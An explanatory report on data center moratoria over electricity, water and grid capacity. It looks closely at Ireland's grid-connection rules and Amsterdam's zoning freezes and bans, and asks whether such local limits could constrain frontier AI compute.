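# Local data center moratoria over electricity, water and grid strain, and their use as a limit on frontier AI

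## What a data center moratorium is and why power and water limit building

A data center moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications for new data centers, usually while a government writes new rules. A ban is a halt with no end date. Since 2019, cities, counties, states and electricity grid operators have adopted such halts, including in Amsterdam, Dublin, Singapore, New York, Texas and many smaller places in the United States. They mostly cite local concerns about electricity, cooling water, land and noise.

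Companies also train and run their most capable AI models in this kind of building. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would stop new data center construction until the United States has legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", according to the WilmerHale law firm alert *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Local moratoria do not state that aim. Could they still constrain frontier AI, and could they do so with public consent?

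Consent is the harder part, because people's agreement to a decision depends partly on the reasons they hear for it. A county that halts a project over water when its real aim is to slow AI is acting on a pretext, even if the water complaint is accurate. A pretext can affect whether a court upholds the decision. It can also affect the decision's legitimacy, meaning whether people have reason to accept it given who made it, how, on what stated reasons and with what results.

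### Megawatts and households

A data center holds computers that store, process and transmit data, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Its size is usually measured by power. One megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and one gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, puts traditional data centers at 10 to 25 MW and large AI centers at more than 100 MW.

The industry calls very large data centers hyperscale but has no agreed threshold for the term. The US Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives an industry definition of at least 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet and more than 100 MW. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) sets the floor area ten times higher. Governments that restrict hyperscale sites set their own legal thresholds for power or land, so the same project can be restricted in one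 place but not in another.

A worked example gives a sense of scale. Power is a rate, and energy is that rate multiplied by time. A 100 MW site running at full load through all 8,760 hours of a year uses

100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

The average US household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, according to *Energy use in homes*, a page from EIA, the US government's energy statistics office. Dividing the site's annual use by that figure gives about 83,000 households. The result varies widely by state. EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* gives 2022 averages from 6,178 kilowatt-hours in Hawaii to 14,774 in Louisiana, so the same site would use as much electricity as roughly 142,000 homes in Hawaii or 59,000 in Louisiana.

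The full-load figure is also an upper bound. In an illustrative calculation cited by the Congressional Research Service, the IEA assumes that a data center averages 55% of its maximum load over the year, which would bring the example down to 482 GWh, or about 46,000 households. *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a guide from the construction trade association AGC, puts large campuses above 90%, which would raise the example to at least 75,000 households. This difference affects the yearly total but matters much less to a grid operator, who has to be ready for the full 100 MW.

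The largest AI sites are now ten times that size. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026. Epoch AI expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. These figures cover only the computers. Epoch AI by default adds 20% for cooling and other losses at such companies, which would bring New Carlisle to about 1,240 MW.

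### Frontier compute, training and inference

Frontier compute is the computing capacity used to train and run the most capable AI models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts the chips available to each leading developer, whoever owns them, because Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs from cloud companies. Frontier compute is only part of all AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A moratorium that stops a gigawatt of data centers therefore stops less than a gigawatt of frontier compute, and the exact amount is usually unknown.

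Training is how a model learns patterns from data, and inference is running the finished model to answer a request. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a recent frontier training run takes about 10²⁶ calculations and a single chatbot response about 10¹⁴, so one run takes as many calculations as roughly a trillion responses. Companies use several times as much compute on experiments and models they never release as on the final training run.

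Training and inference make different demands on a site. Inference can run in many locations, and for some uses it helps to be near the customer. Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially* notes that training has historically needed a great deal of power in one spot, but adds that developers may have to spread future runs over several sites to get around local limits on power delivery. If they can do that cheaply, a refusal in any one place hinders them less.

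### Why a grid can be full in one place

*Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) divides the grid into three systems: power plants, high-voltage transmission lines that move electricity over long distances, and low-voltage distribution lines that bring it to most homes and businesses. Power reaches a new customer only if every part of the grid along the way has spare capacity. Grid congestion means that the lines and substations serving an area lack capacity, even if power plants generate enough electricity.

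Suppose a substation can carry 300 MW and its customers draw 260 MW in their busiest hour. A 100 MW data center cannot connect there, even if distant power plants have spare capacity, because the substation can carry only 40 MW more. The site needs a larger substation, another line or its own generator. Some regions have enough capacity on their power lines but too little dispatchable generation, meaning power plants or storage that operators can turn on when needed, unlike wind and solar.

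On a mild spring night the customers in this example might draw only 150 MW, and the data center would fit easily, as it would for most of the year. Lawson and colleagues find that the United States as a whole also has enough generation and transmission for new demand in most hours. Planners, however, have to size the system for the few hours when demand peaks, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. The site's annual use of 876 GWh is little help with this, because planners need to know whether it will be drawing its full 100 MW at five o'clock in a heat wave.

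A data center's promise to cut its power use at peak times can therefore be very valuable. Ostrovsky reports an estimate that US data centers could free 76 GW of grid capacity by cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, if they made the cuts at peak times. For the 100 MW site, that would be about 2.2 GWh, or 22 hours at full power. The IEA recommends that grid operators consider "non-firm" connections, which give customers power sooner if they accept interruptions. The whole 76 GW may not be available. Ostrovsky notes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy, and Lawson and colleagues quote Google as pointing to services and hospital customers that need constant power.

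### Cooling: water in exchange for electricity

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how data centers remove this heat in two stages. First, air or liquid carries it away from the servers. If liquid is used, it circulates in a closed loop, so this stage consumes no water. The heat must then leave the building. Dry coolers release it into the outside air, also without using water. Evaporative systems, such as cooling towers, spray water over warm surfaces, where it evaporates and carries the heat away, so the operator must keep replacing it. A developer can therefore truthfully describe a site as closed-loop even if its second stage needs millions of gallons of water a day.

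Cooling data centers with water saves electricity. According to technology companies' own figures, collected by Han and colleagues, water-cooled data centers use 25 to 35% less power than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. The gap looks smaller over a whole year. At one company's two sites in Nevada, the ratio of total energy to computing energy was 6.4 to 10.2% higher at the mostly dry-cooled site. The savings come mainly on hot afternoons, when the grid has the least spare capacity, so a town that withholds water may increase peak electricity demand.

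Water systems also have to be built for peak demand, with pipes, pumps and treatment plants large enough for the busiest day. The Congressional Research Service cites average on-site water use of about 190,000 gallons a day for a 100 MW data center, across cooling methods. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of computers with evaporative cooling generally needs an allocation of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons for the peak day, and more in hot climates. They find that a data center's water use on its busiest day often reaches six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times.

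When a developer applies for water, the utility checks how much more its equipment could deliver and how much of its supply it has not yet promised to anyone. The smaller amount is the most it can offer. A utility can therefore turn away a new customer that wants less water than some existing customers already use. A surplus in the next county rarely helps, because water is much harder to move over long distances than electricity.

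### How a large site gets built

A developer first finds land with access to power and water, then checks the zoning, the local rules on what an owner may build where. Local codes commonly class data centers as industrial, according to the law firm Reed Smith's guide *Data Centers* (2025). If the code does not allow a data center on the site, the developer must request a rezoning or a special permit, which can require public hearings. Officials then review the site plan, including traffic, drainage, noise and backup generators.

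Environmental permits come next or at the same time, and cover things such as generator exhaust, wetlands, stormwater and wastewater. Some need federal approval, but the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* explains that siting typically falls to state and local authorities because a data center occupies a single, bounded site.

A grid connection, called interconnection in the US, is permission to draw a stated amount of power from the network, plus the equipment to do so. The utility studies how the new demand would affect the grid at peak hours. If it finds a risk to reliability, the customer must wait until the missing lines, substations or power plants are built. Projects that have requested a connection form the connection queue, and many of them will never be built. AGC estimates that utility coordination and the necessary construction take 24 to more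 than 60 months. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the connection can easily be the slowest part of a project.

The developer also needs an agreement for water and sewer capacity, and finally building and fire-safety permits for construction. Much of this happens in parallel, and early approval doesn't guarantee that the project will go ahead. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns in *Data Centers and the Limits of Federal Infrastructure Ambition* that a sponsor can have land, preliminary permits and waiting customers, and then discover that the deal has failed because of the power timeline or local politics.

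### Where each restriction acts

| Restriction | Who imposes it | Step at which it acts | What the developer can still try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning pause | City or county | Land and zoning | A site across the boundary |
| Permit pause | State | Environmental permits | A smaller project, or one that needs none of the affected permits |
| Refused connection | Utility, grid operator or regulator | Grid connection | On-site generation, or another part of the grid |
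| Refused water allocation | Water utility | Water supply | Dry cooling, with a larger electrical load |
| Ballot measure | Voters | Usually land and zoning | A lawsuit, a later vote or another town |
| National construction halt | National legislature | Construction | A site abroad |

A ballot measure differs from a zoning pause mainly in that voters decide it. It can apply to the same step and can be temporary or permanent. Zoning pauses tend to be short. WilmerHale says many governments rescind them or let them lapse once permanent standards are ready, and advises developers that those standards may matter more than the pause.

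Almost every restriction exempts projects that developers had applied for, or officials had approved, before a cut-off date. Even without a written exemption, a developer may claim vested rights, a legal protection for people who have spent money in reliance on a permit. A higher government can also override a local rule by law, which lawyers call preemption. Developers may also build elsewhere, which is called displacement. If every blocked project moves elsewhere, the moratorium changes where data centers are built without reducing their number.

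A developer that is refused a grid connection can still build on the same site by using on-site generation, which means producing its own power, usually from natural gas. This is expensive because a site that relies on its own gas plant needs spare capacity to ensure a steady supply. The IEA calculates that it has to build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it needs. An industry count cited by Lawson and colleagues found that developers intended to use on-site generation for a quarter of planned US data center capacity, and that about 2 GW of it, or 2.2% of what they had announced, was running by mid-2026.

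## Dublin: grid connections restricted from 2021 and reopened on conditions in 2025

Since December 2025, a large data center in Ireland has had to provide generation, on site or nearby, to get a grid connection. Previously, on-site generation was only a way around a refused connection. The rule ended four years in which the grid operators made few connection offers to data centers, even as data centers' electricity use nearly doubled.

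Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) found that data centers used 1,240 GWh in 2015, or 5% of the country's metered electricity. By 2025 they used 7,663 GWh, or 23%, equal to a constant draw of about 875 MW. All other use rose by only 8% over the decade, so data centers account for about 77% of the growth in national consumption. They now use more than urban households (18%) but less than all households (28%). The source data has no category for data centers, so the CSO identifies them by searching for operators' names and checking what the biggest electricity customers do, and it may miss some sites.

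### The 2021 direction

EirGrid, which runs Ireland's high-voltage network, has had a data center policy since June 2019. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), the policy provided for flexible demand in "constrained" areas, where the network was short of capacity, and made firm capacity available only once a site had installed its own dispatchable generation.

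By 2021 EirGrid thought this was not enough. That June the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), Ireland's energy regulator, asked for views on what to do next. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The CRU's 3 Criteria for the Connection of Data Centres* lists the options: keep EirGrid's policy, stop connecting new data centers for several years, or have grid operators prioritize applications from sites that would strain the grid least. The Department of Enterprise told the CRU that a moratorium would be "disproportionate and inequitable", according to The Journal's *Energy regulator decides against moratorium on new data centres connecting to grid*. The CRU rejected a moratorium, and Friends of the Earth Ireland, an environmental group, complained that it had given only a short explanation.

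The CRU published its decision, numbered CRU/21/124, on 23 November 2021. It directed EirGrid and ESB Networks, which runs the local distribution lines, to assess each data center application on these points:

- whether the site is in a constrained or unconstrained part of the electricity system
- whether it can bring dispatchable generation or storage at least equal to its demand
- whether it can cut its consumption when the grid operator asks

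The June proposal would have put weak applications at the back of the line. Under the harsher final direction, an operator would not process an application at all unless it was satisfied that an offer would be consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU did not rank the criteria and left the operators a lot of discretion, reasoning that they knew their own networks best.

The stated reason was security of supply. In an answer in the Oireachtas (2024), Ireland's parliament, a minister attributed the direction to EirGrid's advice about both supply and network constraints. Ireland was short of power plants at peak hours, and some regions also lacked network capacity. A data center with its own generators can help with both problems, provided the generators run when the grid is short of power and are close enough to reduce the load on congested lines.

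### A moratorium in all but name

New Power's *Security of supply risk* reported at the time that the CRU said its policy "removed the need for" a moratorium, though the CRU reserved the right to impose one later. *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*, by the law firm William Fry, describes the criteria as so onerous that they amounted to a de facto moratorium, even though the CRU considered a moratorium inappropriate and contrary to government policy. Duggan (2025), in *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers*, calls the policy a de facto ban around Dublin and reports that investment in new Irish sites had largely stopped.

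Much depended on how the operators judged location. They used what the CRU later described as a "broader regional approach", so a site near Dublin could fail because its region was constrained, even if the nearest substation had room. A developer could offer to build generators to make up for a bad location, but the direction did not say how much generation would be enough.

In practice, the direction looks a lot like a moratorium. It had no end date, and a developer could in principle still get a connection offer, but the CRU spent the whole period writing replacement rules, with a call for evidence in 2022, a review in 2023, a consultation in 2024 and a draft in February 2025. Its legitimacy is odd, because the near-halt came about through technical assessments of individual applications, under a regulator that had publicly decided against a moratorium.

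### Why consumption kept rising

The CSO's yearly figures show no sign of a freeze, although growth did slow from 2023.

| Year | Data center use (GWh) | Increase on previous year (GWh) | Growth | Share of national use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 | 540 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 982 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 1,261 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 1,066 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 634 | 10% | 22% |
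| 2025 | 7,663 | 690 | 10% | 23% |

Data centers' electricity use kept rising after the 2021 direction mainly because of its exemptions. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the direction covered pending applications but not data centers that already had a connection or a fully signed connection agreement. A new site usually draws much less than its agreement allows until its operator has filled it with servers. For example, a data center that had signed for 100 MW and was using 30 MW in 2021 could more than triple its consumption without further permission. The Echo's *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022* reports that the CSO attributed that year's increase to existing sites using more and new ones joining the grid.

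The later slowdown is consistent with the restriction working after a delay, as developers used up their old contracts. It could also reflect weaker demand or slow construction, and the yearly totals cannot separate these causes. Much of the contracted capacity is still unused. The CRU cites an EirGrid forecast, based on demand already under contract, that data centers' electricity use will rise from 9.4 terawatt-hours (9,400 GWh) in 2025 to 14.6 in 2034, or 31% of national demand that year. The CSO counted only 7.7 terawatt-hours for 2025, so the forecast may be too high or cover more sites. But even a much lower forecast would mean years of growth without any new connection offers.

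Data centers could also keep growing by using gas. The 2021 direction applied only to electricity connections, so a developer could ask for a gas connection and generate its own power. The CSO's metered figures probably exclude most self-generated power. If so, gas use comes on top of the growth in the table and explains little of it. It is unclear how much gas-powered capacity developers built during the restriction, but CRU analysis reported in The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to be offered cut-price gas* (2026) found that 17 planned data centers would need as much gas as six large power stations or 2.6 million homes. The CRU warned that it would be hard to source enough gas in extreme cold.

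A freeze on new grid connections may not slow the growth of computing for years, because developers can take more than a decade to fill the capacity they have already secured.

### The conditions of December 2025

On 12 December 2025 the CRU replaced the direction with a new policy, CRU/2025236. It applies to data centers but not to other large electricity users. The CRU's reasons were that data centers increase their contracted demand quickly and draw power at a constant rate around the clock.

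What a developer must provide depends on the site's maximum import capacity, the most power it may draw from the grid. The policy gives this capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data center, one MVA is close to one megawatt.

| Maximum import capacity | Generation or storage required | New renewables required |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | None | None |
| 1 MVA to under 10 MVA | Enough to match full capacity, normally on the data center's own connection | 80% of yearly demand |
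| 10 MVA or more | Enough to match full capacity, on site or nearby, with a separate meter and grid connection | 80% of yearly demand |

The thresholds apply to the whole project, so a developer cannot get under them by splitting a site into several applications.

Generation must match the data center's capacity after "de-rating", a discount for the times when a plant is likely to be unavailable. If the discount for a gas plant were 15%, a 100 MW data center would need about 118 MW of gas capacity. The generators must also sell into the wholesale market. Arthur Cox (2025), another law firm, explains that "nearby" means electrically close, with no set distance, and that several data centers may share one generator. A large site cannot start operating or move up to its full capacity until the matching generation is running. If the generation later proves unreliable, the grid operators can reduce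 how much power the data center may draw.

In return, the site is exempt from orders to cut its demand in a grid emergency. The CRU had earlier proposed making flexible demand compulsory, but replaced this with the generation rule. Data centers in Ireland can therefore connect without agreeing to cut demand at peak times, even though such cuts can free a lot of grid capacity. William Fry points out that data centers could still lose power if the operators have to shed load in a full system crisis.

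The operators still consider location, including for the smallest sites, but they must now assess the particular site instead of the wider region. They must also regularly publish information on where the network has spare capacity. If they reject a developer's application, they must give reasons based on "objective and justified criteria". Lawyers disagree about which applications the new policy covers. William Fry reads it as applying to existing and future applications, while DLA Piper thinks the operators will probably keep processing older applications under the 2021 direction.

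### What the 80% rule asks of a 100 MW site

The CRU added the 80% requirement after its February draft. The electricity must come from new renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland that have never received state renewable subsidies. Developers can build wind or solar farms themselves or sign long-term contracts with companies that do.

The 100 MW data center from the earlier example, running at full load all year, uses 876 GWh. The rule therefore requires

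876 GWh × 0.80 = about 701 GWh of new renewable electricity a year.

Wind farms produce much less than their maximum over a year because the wind varies. The ratio of actual to maximum output is called the capacity factor. At a capacity factor of 30%, the site needs

701 GWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.30) = 0.267 GW, or about 267 MW of wind.

That is more than two and a half times the size of the data center. If the site averages 55% of its maximum load, as the IEA assumes in its illustration, it needs about 385 GWh a year, or 147 MW of wind.

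The rule counts electricity over a year, not hour by hour, so surplus renewable power on a windy night can offset what the site uses on a calm evening, when its power may come mostly from gas. Developers also have six years to comply from when the data center first receives power. At full load, the 100 MW site could use 5,256 GWh in that time. However, its developer must present a credible plan for the renewable projects before connecting and report on progress every year. If the site misses the target after six years, the operators can cut its import capacity to the level its renewables support.

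### The dispute in 2026

Debate over data centers has continued under the new policy. The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an Oireachtas committee heard projections that data centers would account for about 35% of Irish electricity demand by 2035. The committee also heard that the new AI sites need more power than 100,000 homes.

Growth beyond existing contracts could be even larger. The Irish Times' *Data centre electricity demand could exceed entire power usage of Irish Republic* (2026) reports that a government-backed policy aims to accommodate up to 5.8 GW of additional data centers by 2040. At full load, these would use about 50,800 GWh a year, over one and a half times Ireland's total metered consumption in 2025. At 55% load, they would use about 27,900 GWh, or 85% of Ireland's 2025 consumption. But the 5.8 GW is far from certain.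 Arthur Cox traces the same figure to early responses to a market survey by the electricity and gas network operators, and developers often express interest in more than they build.

Industry's main complaint is lost investment. Duggan reports that before the rules changed, industry groups argued that Ireland was missing out on global capital during the AI building boom. The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026) reports further complaints ten months later, in October, that delays in getting grid connections deter developers, along with a lobbyist's claim that the "stroke of a pen" could solve the problems. DLA Piper calls some of the requirements onerous and says it is unclear how operators will decide what counts as nearby generation. Data center companies are also worried about upcoming technical standards for how their equipment must behave during grid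 faults.

Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and the legal charity ClientEarth have gone to court to overturn the CRU's data center policy. They argue in Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) that it would lock the country into expensive, high-emitting fossil gas for years. RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reports that their case is based on Ireland's Climate Act and the EU's energy efficiency directive. The Sinn Féin politician Lynn Boylan goes further, arguing in *Supreme Court ruling leaves CRU data centre policy legally untenable* that the CRU could "just say no" to data centers that conflict with climate obligations, and that it never considers doing so.

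Matt O'Neill of the Institute of International and European Affairs, a Dublin think tank, took a middle position. He told The Irish Times (2026) that the 80% target was a step change, but conceded that the six-year period could mean significant fossil fuel use in the short term. That seems right, since the rule is demanding once it takes effect and the critics' case is strongest for the years before then.

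Gas has become a separate dispute, in addition to the one over whether households are paying for grid expansion. In early September the Irish Times reported that data centers would get cheaper gas if they accepted possible interruptions. By the end of the month the regulator had ruled out reduced prices, according to *Reduced gas prices for data centres ruled out by energy regulator* (Ní Aodha, 2026).

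The High Court began hearing the environmental groups' case on 17 November 2026. The CRU's lawyers denied that it had breached climate law and argued that its primary role is to protect security of supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). But the law firm William Fry notes that the Climate Act also requires the CRU to act consistently with national climate objectives. The dispute is partly about how far a grid regulator must use its control over connections to serve aims other than a reliable grid. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect the case to increase regulatory uncertainty, which would make it harder for developers to plan while the case continues.

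It is unclear whether EirGrid or ESB Networks has granted any data center a connection under the new rules. Even a developer with a connection offer would have to get its generators running before the site could operate, so most growth in Irish data center demand over the next few years will probably come from contracts signed before the policy.

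## Amsterdam: repeated stops since 2019 and a national limit on the largest sites

Amsterdam stopped new data centers in 2019 and again in 2023. In 2025 it replaced the second stop with a ban that it does not plan to review until about 2035. The city used its zoning powers, whereas Ireland's regulator used its control over grid connections. As in Dublin, companies could still finish projects they had already started, and one of these will be the largest data center in the city.

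### The stop of July 2019

On 12 July 2019 Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer announced an immediate stop on new data centers. The stop was unexpected in a local market that had been growing by 10 to 15% a year, according to DCD, an industry news site. Officials mainly cited a lack of space. Marieke van Doorninck, the Amsterdam alderman for spatial development, accepted that people who are online all day need data centers somewhere, but said the city had little room for them. The grid was also a concern in Haarlemmermeer. Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Parapluplan datacenters* (2020) explains that data centers had left parts of the municipality short of grid capacity, which held up other building, and that existing zoning plans gave officials too little control over where data centers went.

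Amsterdam used a legal tool called a preparatory decision (*voorbereidingsbesluit*). Dutch officials check building applications against the zoning plan in force, so developers could apply under the old rules while the council writes a new plan. A preparatory decision prevents this by declaring that a new plan is being prepared for an area, after which officials must set aside building applications that conflict with the decision. The council can also forbid owners to change how they use their land or buildings. When Amsterdam used the tool again in 2023, the freeze was to last one year and nobody could appeal against it, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Kennisgeving Voorbereidingsbesluit datacenters* (2023).

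The stop ended in 2020, and both municipalities replaced it with limits on growth. Haarlemmermeer allowed data centers on four campuses, with 750 MVA (about 750 MW) available until 2030, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area*. In December 2020, Amsterdam's council adopted a policy that designated four clusters, set conditions on energy, water and waste heat, and capped growth at 67 MW a year, or 670 MVA by 2030. Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres* reported that the vote in effect extended the permit stop by five years, but the city's documents describe a cap on growth.

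That cap was probably not what held back growth after 2020. Data centers in the city had contracts for 60 MW in 2010 and 150 MW in 2024, according to the city government's current policy (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026). This is an average increase of about 6 MW a year, less than a tenth of what the cap allowed. The comparison is rough, because a connection's capacity can exceed what the customer has contracted for, and the figures come from Liander, the local grid operator, so they may leave out sites connected directly to the national high-voltage network.

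### From a second freeze to a ban

The council soon wanted stricter rules. The 2020 policy was hard to enforce because Amsterdam had more than 450 zoning plans, some of which might still have room for data centers. On 9 November 2023 the council adopted another preparatory decision, this time for Amsterdam alone. Reports often date this stop to December because the city put its draft zoning plan on public display on 28 December. The draft was an "umbrella plan", which changes a single rule in many zoning plans at once.

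Gemeente Amsterdam's draft policy, *Vestigingsbeleid datacenters Amsterdam 2020* (2023), would have cut the growth cap from 670 to 350 MVA, roughly what existing projects needed. The city would have approved other projects only if they served a "demonstrable and direct" Amsterdam interest. The four objectors were the industry's trade association and the operators Global Switch, Equinix and Switch Datacenters. They argued that the grid operator, not the council, is responsible for connection capacity, and that a zoning plan may only pursue spatial aims.

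Amsterdam responded to submissions on its data center zoning plan in *Nota van beantwoording zienswijzen bestemmingsplan Datacenters* (2025). It replaced the total cap and the "Amsterdam interest" test with a simpler ban, which it justified by the need to save land. The ban's legal basis shaped its content, because a council that uses zoning powers has to give land-use reasons, even if an electricity shortage prompted it to act.

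The city executive proposed the ban in April 2025 and the council adopted it on 12 June. It covers new data centers and expansions that take a site above both 2,000 square meters of floor space and 5 MVA. The city can exempt a project in one of the four clusters if the developer had applied or begun preliminary talks before 28 December 2023. Projects in Weesp, which merged with Amsterdam in 2022, do not have to meet that deadline.

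News reports disagree about when the city will consider new sites again. NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025) gives 2030. Computable, a Dutch IT news site, quotes a letter to the council in which alderman Zita Pels gives 2035. The city's replies to the industry support the later date, saying that it could reconsider growth after the grid expansion set out in its development plan for 2035. The policy document runs only to 2030, which may explain the earlier date. But the ban is in the zoning plan, which no longer refers to the policy, so it should stay in force after 2030 unless the council changes it. The city has promised only to reconsider growth, and may still decide against it.

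### Zeewolde and the national limit

The national government acted after a dispute over a much larger site. Meta planned a 200 MW campus in Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, which would have been the largest in the country. DCD reports that Meta initially had planning permission, but the state owned part of the land and the Dutch Senate opposed the project. As a landowner, the state could block the project without any general rule against data centers. Lawmakers decided not to sell the land, and Meta dropped the plan in 2022. The site's zoning no longer allows data centers.

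On 16 February 2022 the interior ministry introduced an interim ban on new hyperscale data centers, using a national version of the preparatory decision. CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed* explains that the government wanted to control where such sites were built because they use a lot of power. The ban applied to sites of at least 10 hectares with at least 70 MW of electrical capacity. Buildings that functioned as one data center counted as a single site. The ministry exempted Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland, two municipalities on the edge of the country that already had hyperscale sites and, according to the government, enough space and green power.

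The ministry extended the interim ban in November 2022, and a permanent rule replaced it on 1 January 2024. Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch Data Center Market* notes that the permanent rule allows hyperscale sites at a few locations in the same two municipalities. The rule exempts data centers that already existed or had permission when it took effect. National policy has therefore mostly steered the largest sites to particular places, and companies are still building there. In April 2024, Google began work on a €600 million data center in Groningen, the province that contains Het Hogeland. In July 2026, IO+'s *Microsoft buys land in Middenmeer for a new data center* reported that Microsoft had bought 37.5 hectares in Middenmeer, in Hollands Kroon, for about €44 million. Microsoft had no concrete building plans, but the plot is next to a planned high-voltage substation.

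### What companies could still build

Amsterdam estimates that existing projects could add 350 MVA of connection capacity despite its ban on new data centers, though the total may turn out lower. Data centers in the city had 150 MW under contract in 2024, so capacity could more than triple if companies build everything.

The city relaxed its cut-off date for exempting projects that developers had already started. The draft plan set the date at 1 July 2023, but after companies called this arbitrary, the city moved it to 28 December, the day it published the plan. Switch Datacenters had applied for a permit on 28 November, nearly three weeks into the freeze, while seeking to triple its connection from 10 to 30 MVA. Officials first set the application aside but later granted it. Global Switch can expand to 65,900 square meters under a 2013 master plan. In the summer of 2026 the regional environmental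 agency, Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied, published a draft decision to grant Equinix a permit for another data center (*Ontwerpbesluit ter inzage gelegd*, 2026).

The best-known exempted project is in the western port area, where the British developer Pure DC is building three 85-meter towers for a single tenant, Microsoft. *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (Dutch News, January 2026) cited research by the newspaper NRC, which found that neither the city's ban nor the national one applied because the plans dated from 2016. According to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the developer applied for the building permit in December 2019, during the first stop, and received it on 6 November 2020, after that stop had ended and a month before the council adopted its growth cap. The province granted environmental permits for the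 three towers in July 2025, and an appeal against them was still pending when the government replied.

Each tower will use 26 MW, or 78 MW in total, according to W.Media's *Microsoft's upcoming data center in Amsterdam raises power and land use concerns* (2026). Press reports have compared the site's electricity use both to that of all households in Haarlem and to that of nearly all households in Amsterdam. Running at full load all year, it would use

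78 MW × 8,760 hours = about 683 GWh,

or as much as roughly 250,000 Dutch households at the city's figure of 2,760 kilowatt-hours each. It will also use up to 420 million liters of industrial water a year for cooling, as Techzine's *Data center for Microsoft consumes up to 420M liters of industrial water* reports. That averages about 300,000 gallons a day.

The national ban might not stop the same project today. Its 78 MW is above the power threshold, but the towers cover less than the 10-hectare land threshold. The province approved each tower separately, and members of the Tweede Kamer (2026) asked whether splitting up a data center this way undermines the ban. According to CMS, buildings that work together count as one site, so splitting alone should not exempt a project. The land threshold is the bigger gap, since a developer can stay below it by building upward, which Amsterdam's own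 policy requires data centers to do to save land.

Exemptions also affect who gets scarce electricity. NVM Business' *Hoe de Nederlandse AI-infrastructuur met vallen en opstaan vorm krijgt* reports that about 600 companies and institutions in Amsterdam were waiting for a grid connection while the towers were still being built. A lobbyist for Dutch data center companies complained that American firms were taking nearly all the capacity. The city said it honored old plans to protect companies that had relied on earlier rules, but this also favors whoever applied first, regardless of how useful their project is to the city.

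### Was the grid already full?

The Dutch Data Center Association called the 2023 freeze "symbol politics" in *DDA disapproves establishment decision by Municipality of Amsterdam*. It argued that grid congestion in the province was already blocking growth and that the freeze would do nothing to fix it. The timing supports this, since TenneT, which runs the national high-voltage network, had said on 18 October 2023, three weeks before the council acted, that the grid in North Holland was full. The Municipality of Amsterdam does not expect large users to get new or bigger connections until about 2032. National rules also let housing, schools, healthcare and emergency services move up the waiting list. A developer without a connection would probably have had to wait until the 2030s even without the freeze.

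The city's account partly supports the association. The city says developers have proposed no data centers since 2020 beyond those it already knew about, and it doubts that they would have used the rest of the 670 MVA.

The city defends the ban mainly on grounds of land and housing. Without further growth in data centers, Liander can build three fewer substations, which saves about 21,000 square meters plus space for cables and safety zones. The city wants this space for homes and other uses, and it wants to keep business parks open to other kinds of companies. Equinix replied that data centers can build their own substations, but the city pointed out that these would still draw on TenneT's overloaded network.

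This defense is stronger than it first appears, because the ban has already changed plans for the grid. The city, the port and the two grid operators work together on congestion in Taskforce Netcongestie Amsterdam. The task force's *Ontwikkelingskader Elektriciteitsvoorziening Amsterdam 2035* leaves further data center growth out of its demand forecast because the city had ruled it out. Largely as a result, it drops three planned Liander substations and two TenneT ones. The ban may therefore matter most in the 2030s. A developer who applies in 2035 could find the grid full partly because planners assumed that no more data centers would come.

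The effects of a ban and a full grid are hard to separate in the market figures. The 2019 stop is a somewhat better test because it came four years before TenneT declared the whole provincial grid full. The trade association blames that stop for a sharp fall in international demand, which it says moved elsewhere in Europe. Edgar van Essen, who runs Switch Datacenters, told DCD that foreign customers thought all of Amsterdam had closed, although the two municipalities made up less than 20% of the area. He also believes the stop was politically motivated.

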